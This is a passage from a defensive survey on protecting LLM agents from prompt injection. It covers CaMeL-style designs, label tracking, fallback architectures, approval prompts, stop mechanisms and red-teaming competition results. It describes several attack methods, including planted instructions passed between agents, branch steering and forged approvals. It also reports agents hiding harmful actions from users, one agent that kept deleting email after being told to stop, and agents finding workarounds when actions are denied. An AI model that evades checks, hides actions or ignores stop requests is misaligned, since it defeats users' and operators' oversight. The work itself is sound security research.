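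### Six patterns for narrower agents

Some agents can use simpler defenses. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable safety guarantees, and ask what more limited agents can do safely. They hold that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six design patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible.

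| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Reacting to results, or doing anything not on the list | Very little through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan in light of what it finds | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
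| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Passing free text from the documents to the acting model | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, another reads untrusted text without tools | Letting the planner read the data | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Any step the program did not anticipate | Corrupt values, or influence which existing branch runs |
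| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's wording before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need | Influence the first action, but not the reply |

The last pattern addresses hostile text in the user's own message, which the others mostly do not. In the paper's example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the customer's words before the model presents the offers.

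How much usefulness an agent loses under these patterns depends on its job. A customer-service bot that sends people a link to their last order or to the password page loses almost nothing as an action selector. Map-reduce works well for invoices because a yes or no for each file is enough to decide which to send to the accounts department. Among the paper's ten case studies, an assistant that finds and sorts files could use any of four patterns, but a software engineering agent could use only the dual LLM pattern, because a programmer's next step usually depends on what the last file contained.

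### Successors and products in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 extends these designs to settings the originals did not cover, including teams of agents. Teams need their own protection because the handover between agents can fail even when each agent keeps its own boundary. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents handled the database safely, but the coordinating agent then put the summary, including an instruction the researchers had planted in the database, into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

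The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

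Attacks in this test succeeded against undefended GPT-4.1 36.1% of the time and never against undefended GPT-5.5, in 949 attempts each. So this benchmark can barely measure what CaMeL adds to the newest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such models are safe, because attackers who could adapt their methods in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

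CaMeLoT adds a check before the program starts. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker, a program that explores every possible path, to check it against a set of rules. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must never cut a computer off the network without approval. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the program reached the line that disconnects the computer, perhaps after a long and costly analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before it runs and shows the privileged model the faulty path so that the model can repair the plan.

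CaMeLoT can also require the agent to close or escalate every ticket it opens. Schneider's monitor could not enforce such a rule because it works only from past actions, but a checker can follow a finished plan to its end. The plan may still fail if the ticket system is down. CaMeLoT can also reject some safe plans because of how it simplifies loops.

Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner must prepare for windows it will never see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write out the likely situations beforehand. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. For coding agents, *Flowsh* (2026) extends labels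 to the command line. Like Tether, it holds back file changes until it has checked them, and its file labels persist between sessions.

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. By default, the feature hides all untrusted results from the main model, so the agent needs a second model call whenever it has to process them. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its data as trusted and public. AARM has the opposite default for sensitivity. Microsoft has asked users whether it should adopt a stricter default, which seems advisable for a security feature because developers will forget to label some tools.

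Microsoft's Agent Control Specification can also compare labels with what each tool may accept. It relies on the host to track and supply the labels, as it does for the rest of the snapshot.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests, such as "Pay the bill in this file" and "do what Alice asks in her email", can't be fully planned until something has read the file or the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to programs that fixed their plan too early. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued because it had no branch for that case.

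Garby and colleagues respond by allowing explicit exceptions in their language, LLMbda. The planning model can "endorse" an untrusted value, marking it as trusted, but must write the endorsement into the plan before reading any outside data. Their agent, Randori, also runs its plan in a simulated environment, where it can correct mistakes without exposure to real data. Using GPT-5.2 with enforcement on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice CaMeL's rate with policies enabled. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsements lowered the rate from 75% to 62.5%.

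Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL failed on the same kind of case in its original evaluation, and the paper places such cases outside CaMeL's threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a defence against planted instructions, but the user still loses money. Without endorsement, LLMbda blocks both the attack and the genuine payment.

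### Labels that spread and labels that go missing

The rule that the stricter label wins can only make labels stricter. Microsoft acknowledges that after an untrusted bug report enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. The company is considering labels that cover single messages or expire. Costa and colleagues point to research on identifying which inputs mattered to a model's answer and regenerating the answer from those alone, so that it can carry a looser label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that hiding data in variables reduces the spread of strict labels but slows the agent down, and calls for principled rules on when to relax a label. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes work on finding another way to finish a task when a restriction blocks the current one.

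Every relaxation could also allow a leak. Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a short untrusted answer through, an auditor can't tell from the run whether it was the harmless exception the designers intended. They prefer endorsements because these are at least visible in the program, but concede that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing too much.

They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Its interpreter could fail to mark a value as secret when the value depended on a secret condition elsewhere in the program. When a plan failed, CaMeL tried again through a loop outside the tracked part of the system, so a pattern of failures could gradually reveal a secret. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original authors, accept that multi-CaMeL inherits the first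 gap and say it needs repair, but they say the second does not apply because multi-CaMeL never retries.

By design, FIDES's guarantee covers secrets that the agent passes directly to a tool, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that covering such inferences would in practice mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for LLMbda, with proofs checked in Lean. Roughly, for plans without endorsements, changing the secret data can't change what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

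### Wrong content that breaks no rule

Even perfect tracking would leave an attacker some influence. If an agent summarises three emails for a manager, an attacker can use one of them to make the isolated model return an empty summary. The agent still sends the right kind of message to the right person, so the label checks don't block it. Costa and colleagues say a stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted. That would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from sending the summaries it was asked for, since ordinary incoming mail is untrusted.

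False content can also determine which steps of a plan an agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes closing any cookie notice. In their tests, an agent that followed its program exactly clicked an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice and ended up on another website. The labels used for email help little here, because the same click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what the first had found, but they expect any defence of this kind to remain probabilistic.

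## What to do when an action is not allowed to proceed

Blocking an action leaves the agent partway through a task, so the designer also has to decide what happens next. Control engineers have worked on this problem for decades because they can't simply switch off an aircraft's controller in flight.

### The Simplex architecture

One well-known answer is the Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001). It lets a complex controller that nobody can fully verify run the system only as long as a simple, verified controller could still take over safely.

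Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. An engineer has a slow program that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but can't add, change or delete any. A small verified checker then checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

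Steering commands have no such simple test of correctness. The monitor instead predicts where a command would take the aircraft. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the aircraft stable, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the aircraft is in state x and receives command u. The switching condition is then:

If f(x, u) ∈ R, accept u. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

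Checking only that the next state is safe would not be enough. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that moving systems have inertia, so by the time a state is visibly unsafe it may be too late to correct. An aircraft flying level towards a mountain would pass such a check until shortly before it crashed. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle in service. Its normal controller is sophisticated, but should stay within the limits of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

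### Backup plans instead of a verified backup

The original design requires a backup controller that someone has proved safe, which can be very hard to build. Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by checking each backup plan as the system runs. At every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner produces a sequence that starts with this command and then brings the system to a condition it can safely stay in.
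3. A trusted decision module simulates the sequence. If the whole sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If the sequence is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the previous one.
4. The module issues the first command of the stored sequence and keeps the rest for the next step.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe stored sequence, and the decision module only replaces it with another safe sequence, so the stored sequence is safe at every step. The proof doesn't require the advanced controller or the planner to be correct. In one simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision when they had direct control, but not when the decision module checked their plans.

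Mehmood and colleagues add that safety alone is trivial to guarantee, since a module could reject every new plan. They therefore also prove transparency, which means that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover and the planner and module always find it. Both results depend on an accurate model of how the system responds to commands.

### The aviation standard

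ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets requirements for using this approach in aircraft, mainly drones. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects which output the aircraft follows, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the coverage rule, which is probably the most useful part for other fields. For every condition in which the complex function will operate, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor also has to act early enough for the recovery function to work. If control returns to the complex function too readily, the aircraft may switch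 rapidly back and forth between the complex and recovery functions.

A recovery function can be crude. In a cargo-drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to prevent it from flying over a populated area. The standard also lets a person act as the recovery function, and in one of its examples the pilot is a second backup after an automatic one.

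### Applying this to AI agents

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, argued that Simplex can be used much more widely, to combine two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sorting suits this approach because a sorted list is easy to recognise and a slow, reliable method exists. Most office work has neither advantage. For example, no small verified program can take over from a model halfway through summarising sales figures, and no set of measurements defines how close an inbox is to harm.

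The usual fallback for an office agent is therefore to do nothing. This is fine for the email to the outside partner, because nothing gets worse if it isn't sent. But suppose an agent changing a traveller's hotel cancels the old booking, and then a spending rule refuses the payment for the new one. Both decisions follow the rules, but they leave the traveller without a room. Black-Box Simplex would have allowed the cancellation only after checking that the agent had a safe way to finish. CaMeLoT comes close to this by checking the whole plan, but it doesn't model the hotel's booking system, where the last room may sell while the agent is working.

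Industrial plants are closer to aircraft, with operating limits, written procedures, simulators and people on duty. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models that advise plant operators, and treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. A model can pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it recommends a hold, and can fail after correctly identifying a cooling fault if its remedy breaks a procedure. The test also simulates physical consequences over a period that the model can't shorten, which matters because holding can be dangerous if a reactor is heating up. Misra and colleagues state that the test is offline and does not inherit the guarantees of Simplex.

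The comparison also holds for changes that software can reverse. In Tether, for example, the safe state is the previous state of the files, and the recovery function is discarding the disposable copy. The comparison no longer holds once something has left the system.

Fallbacks can introduce dangers of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but adds the danger of its own failure. An agent's approval queue, timeouts and undo function also need to be examined for the dangers they might add.

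### AARM's decisions and Microsoft's

Most of AARM's five decisions have a counterpart in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification.

| AARM | What happens to the action | Closest Microsoft verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It runs unchanged | Allow, or warn, which also records or displays a warning |
| Deny | It does not run and has no effects | Deny |
| Modify | It runs with changed parameters | Transform |
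| Step up | It waits for a person's approval | Escalate |
| Defer | It waits for more information | None |

The lack of a "defer" verdict fits Microsoft's design, because the policy software keeps no state between calls and so can't track a waiting action. A host could instead hold the action and resubmit it later with a fuller snapshot. A warning doesn't protect against an irreversible action, since the action still goes ahead.

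When an action is denied, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes this behavior as deliberately designed and often useful, for instance when the agent can manage without a sensitive file. It becomes a problem when the user objected to the action's purpose rather than to the particular file. Claude Code's Auto Mode limits this persistence by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

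AARM's rules are most detailed for deferred actions. Suppose the system defers the query for the third-quarter sales figures because it can't establish how sensitive the table is. The email containing the summary depends on that query, so the system must defer the email too. Looking up the leadership team's addresses doesn't depend on the query and should go ahead. Dependence is easy to establish when one call uses another's output as a parameter, but harder when the output would only affect which action the model chooses.

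Each deferral needs a time limit, and the system must deny the action when that limit expires. Errico also requires a limit on how many actions can be waiting in one session. Above that limit, the system denies further actions instead of adding them to the queue. This prevents an unmanageable backlog, but a few ambiguous requests can then halt a session.

The rule for approvals is weaker. Errico requires a time limit on each step-up request but only recommends denial when the time runs out. Under a literal reading, a product could treat an approver's silence as consent and still comply.

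### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses actions when the checking system is unavailable or in error, and fails open if it lets them through unchecked. Under Microsoft's specification, systems fail closed. An error in the policy software produces a denial with its own reason code, which helps an operator tell a fault from a real refusal. An action that needs approval is also blocked if no approval system exists.

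AARM is less consistent. Its first requirement forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. But Errico calls the failure behaviour of code inside the host "configurable", lists failing open as an option, and only recommends failing closed. Similarly, the rules for vendor hooks require failing closed to be available as a setting, which implies that there may be others. On the stricter reading, a product with a fail-open setting can't comply, even if the customer leaves it off. Errico's test for the first requirement wouldn't settle this, because it checks that denied and deferred actions don't run but doesn't include taking the policy engine offline. An auditor would have to add that step.

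Failing closed makes every agent depend on the checking system. If that system is available 99.9% of the time, the agents can't act for almost nine hours a year. AARM doesn't cover attempts to overload the system, so an attacker who can't get a harmful action approved may still be able to stop legitimate ones.

Delaying a sales report by a few hours is much better than a leak. The choice is harder if the agent's job is to revoke stolen credentials or respond to a failing machine, because refusing the action prolongs the danger. F3269's coverage rule helps here because it would require another way to do the job, perhaps a person with separate access, before the agent took it on.

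### What an approver needs to see

When the rules don't settle a case, AARM and Microsoft's specification can both refer it to a person. Rushby observes in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that when things get difficult, current aircraft automation hands the problem to the pilot without warning, whereas human pilots hand over explicitly, with phrases such as "your airplane". An approval prompt that appears after forty unattended steps can put an office worker in much the same position as the pilot of an automated aircraft.

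AARM requires the approver to have access to the full context of the action. For the email to the partner, this would include the address and text, Alice's original request, and the earlier query of the customer table. Without the request and the query, the email would look normal to the approver.

Real approval prompts often show users little about the action they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

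The approval prompt can also be false. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval dialogs or made the displayed action differ from the one that ran. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites related work on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the system executes another. It is safer to build the prompt from the tool call held at the enforcement point than from the model's description, and then to run exactly that call.

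Approvers may also need more choices than yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let people edit an action's parameters before approving it, or attach feedback. An approver could then remove the outside partner from the email's recipients and let it go to the others.

### How well people review actions

The reflex approvals that NIST warns about are known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This doesn't prove users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Measuring carelessness requires showing users actions they should refuse.

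Hyrax reports that when Anthropic had paid testers review an agent's commands, they blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%). The classifier behind Auto Mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why people missed about five in six dangerous commands while still fresh. Confusing prompts may be part of the reason. Paid testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even with these reservations, the gap is too large for manual review to look like a good safeguard against dangerous commands.

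People did better, though still not well, in a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 40.3% of the prompts in which the agent was overstepping its task, compared with 46.1% in an automatic condition and 66.8% among people who had written their own permission policies. The policy writers were asked only about actions that their policies had sent to them, so their higher rate doesn't show that writing policies makes people careless. But their policies didn't make up for the higher approval rate. Among the first 94 participants, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group, although only 16 of the 94 had written policies.

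Many users stop reviewing permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 reports involved users who had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users before a small study. Three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make them go away. The study's system, Conleash, offered narrower permissions, and participants chose these 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. Conleash also let them set lasting limits, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company.

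A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts, by 84% in Claude Code's case. But it needs maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Another option is to ask users about larger decisions, such as whole plans. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people read plans, though it doesn't measure safety, since a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) similarly notes that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

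Reviewing a blocked action requires people who still understand the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs, and that current agent design contributes to this. Their position paper draws on automation research from several fields and includes no measurements of agent users. If they are right, staff who are relied on to catch rare mistakes will get worse at it over time.

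A classifier catches more commands than a person does, but Anthropic's classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. Neither a person nor a classifier should be the only thing that stops an agent from deleting a production database. AARM's fixed prohibitions apply without review by either.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

People also need a way to step in when no rule has been triggered. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an email agent that kept deleting a user's messages in February 2026 after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer hosting it. If a request to stop goes through the model, the model may fail to follow it, as with any other instruction.

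The companion report to the Singapore Consensus makes interruptibility one of its ten principles for managing agents. Operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Casper and Mindermann therefore place the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop and reserve control of it for the surrounding system. Huawei's security policy for HarmonyOS, for example, forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the function that ends a process.

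Shutting the agent down is often too drastic, as the hotel example shows. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which first slows the agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and in critical cases activates a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Redirecting an agent mid-task can also save work that is mostly sound. These milder steps depend on the agent still accepting correction, so they suit an agent that has misunderstood its task better than one that has been hijacked.

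Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The companion report makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the effects where necessary, which may be the organisation using the agent, the platform provider or both. Google Cloud has proposed an "undo stack" that groups an agent's actions into units that can be reversed together. If cancelling the old hotel booking and making the new one formed a single unit, a refused payment would also trigger an attempt to restore the old booking, which could fail if the hotel had already given the room to someone else.

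An action is harder to reverse when it has set off others. Errico calls such effects cascading. If an agent enters a wrong stock level and another system orders goods based on it, correcting the number won't cancel the order. Restoring an entire database to an earlier state could also erase legitimate changes that other people have made since.

The agent's memory may also need restoring, because a planted instruction could otherwise survive the clean-up and cause the same damage in the next session. The companion report recommends that developers build memory checkpoints to restore from.

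## Testing the system before and during use

An organisation that has built these controls needs evidence that they work. For AARM's rule against emailing outsiders after the agent has read personal data, a tester can check whether the rule blocks such an email, whether an attacker can get the data out anyway, and whether the agent can still send the sales report to the leadership team. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a checker that refused everything would block the forbidden email and nearly every attack, but it would also block the sales report.

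### AARM's verification steps

Errico gives a short test for each of AARM's nine requirements, of which the first six are compulsory and the last three are recommended. Several tests check for a receipt, which is a signed record of an action, the decision on it, the reason and the outcome.

| Requirement | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Submits an action that a rule denies, then one that a rule defers | The denied action does not run and leaves a receipt. The deferred action waits and has no effects |
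| Session context | Runs a sequence of actions | The policy engine receives the accumulated context for each later action |
| Policy evaluation | Sets up a policy for each of the four special classes | The engine treats each class correctly, and defers when the context is ambiguous |
| Decisions | Sets up policies that produce each of the five decisions | The system carries out each one, and later resolves the deferred action |
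| Receipts | Generates receipts for allowed, denied and deferred actions, and for one that needs approval | Every field is present and the signature is valid |
| Identity | Submits actions from different users and sessions | The receipts name the right ones, even after a deferral |
| Drift | Sets a threshold and runs a sequence that gradually leaves the request | The system escalates or defers, even if no single step looks unusual |
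| Monitoring data | Connects a security platform | The events arrive in the right format |
| Least privilege | Submits a read operation | The credential issued for it cannot write |

To test interception with the email rule, the tester could have a test agent query the customer table and then submit an email to a test address outside the company. The tester should then check that no email arrived, because the requirement is that nothing happens on the target system. A checker that recorded a refusal after the mail server had sent the message would fail. The tester would also look for a receipt that names the rule and gives the reason. The tester can submit the tool calls directly, so the test doesn't require fooling a language model.

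These steps confirm that each mechanism exists and works on an example. Besides lacking a test with the policy engine offline, they leave modified actions out of the receipt test, although AARM requires receipts for all actions. They also don't include a search for ways to reach a tool without passing the checker, even though Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor was that it can't be bypassed.

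A rule can also catch one example of a forbidden action and miss a slightly different version. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four checkers on 33 variants of forbidden actions, all of which would have had a real effect in the test environment. The strictest checker permitted only the calls that the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

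| Checker | Variants it would let through | Attacks that succeeded, one attempt | Attacks that succeeded, up to 25 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 of 33 | 53% | 85% |
| Simple parameter checks | 18 of 33 | 15% | 85% |
| Hardened parameter checks | 6 of 33 | 15% | 31% |
| Only what the task requires | 1 of 33 | 4% | 8% |

The first column of results comes from running the checkers' code. The success rates also depend on a simulated model, whose behaviour the team had to assume. The two middle rows are still a useful warning, because the simple and hardened checks looked equally good against single attempts, and a tester who submitted one standard forbidden action would probably have passed both.

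### How attack benchmarks work

AgentDojo (2024) is the historical starting point for testing whether an agent resists prompt injection. It gives an agent simulated tools and a user's task, and places an attacker's instruction in the text one of the tools returns. After the run, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and researchers have run most of the test cases with a fixed set of attack texts. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempted attacks that succeed.

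Fixed attacks of this kind are no longer very useful for testing the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. The benchmark is also a poor test of an outside checker when the model resists every attack, as GPT-5.5 did in the multi-CaMeL study, because the model never makes the tool call that the checker is supposed to refuse.

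### Two public competitions

People can find attacks that aren't on a fixed list, and several organisations have paid the public to look for them. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for $171,800 in prizes. The models had simulated tools and rules to follow, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

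*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to commit violations. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model committed every kind of violation in the competition. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Hidden attacks are a particular concern for agents, which spend much of their time reading text that their users didn't write. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

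Gray Swan held a second competition with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several developers, this time only on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 frontier models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

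By this measure, 8,648 attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped design the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises both that participants beat every model at least once and that the models differed sharply. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rarely true.

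These rates count only attacks that the agent also hid, so they understate how often it took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in its answer in roughly half of those. A security team might want to count all of them, because if an agent emails out customer data, the company has lost the data whether or not the agent mentions it.

However, participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants put uneven effort into different models.

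Both competitions tested models with tools, not complete systems with an outside checker. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the second competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The report also describes a newer public bounty for attacks on production agent hosts, which are closer to what organisations deploy.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

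Testing against a fixed list lets the designer know the attacks in advance, even though a real attacker can study the defence first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) let attackers do this with 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that change the prompt, the success rate on AgentDojo rose from as low as 1% with the benchmark's own attacks to above 95% with the new ones. Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from getting forbidden content from a model, not to stop prompt injection. All of them tried either to make the model resist attacks or to detect an attack from its text, and none enforced fixed rules on tool calls from outside the model.

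Newer models are harder to attack, but they are still vulnerable. Kurakin and colleagues report that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger automated attacker that could reliably beat models that public benchmarks had rated as robust. Every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

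In this test, the attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutoring session. The test measured whether a model obeys planted instructions, but a model that records a heart rate on a stranger's instruction might still refuse a harmful request, such as sending out passwords. The team responds that harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. They also switched off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, so these results too concern the models alone.

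If attackers improve along with the models, a low attack success rate may not hold a few months later. CAISI therefore wants security tests to keep changing as attackers do.

### Tests with enforcement outside the model

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that the outside checkers CaMeL, FIDES and Progent earned most of their good results against fixed attacks rather than attackers who adapt, as the 12 broken defences had. They accept that a fixed rule is probably harder to beat than a detector. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, rather than wording that the detector doesn't recognise.

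The team retested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent lowered the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the adapted attack can't have been very strong, since it did worse than the standard ones. The team describes the result as a single small data point from one attack template and a weak model.

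Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small real models from the Qwen2.5 family, running 156 attack episodes for each combination of model and defence. Their results show the model's failures separately from the system's. With the strictest checker, the models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the checker let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%.

A defence that marks untrusted text and runs a detector did even better on the larger model, which then never obeyed the attacker. The attacks were fixed, though, and Nasr and colleagues overturned perfect scores of this kind. In simulations with a fully compromised model, the detectors failed completely, but the strictest checker still blocked every severe action. The simulations assumed that detectors weaken under repeated attempts, which the result for the larger real model contradicts.

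A tester can force the model to obey injected instructions so that the result doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 in a system called Elba. Whenever a subordinate agent received a planted instruction, the test deleted the rest of that agent's prompt, so the agent worked directly for the attacker. Elba resisted all 735 injections with its policies on and 425 with them off.

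This design suits a system whose model is untrusted because it tests the checker even when the model would have ignored the attack. Its results should also stay useful longer than those of a test that measures how easily one model is fooled. However, it can't find failures that depend on an attacker planning several steps to get around the policies.

### Whether the agent still finishes its work

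Elba's perfect score came at a price. The table gives both results from the same 735 runs.

| Elba with Claude Opus 4.7 | Injections resisted | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 425 (58%) | 523 (71%) |
| With policies | 735 (100%) | 351 (48%) |

The first column favors using the policies. Given the second, the choice depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and whether people can do the unfinished tasks themselves. The paper defends strict policies by arguing that they never miss a violation, even if they block a lot of legitimate work. That is true of violations of the policy as written, but the policy may not cover every harmful action.

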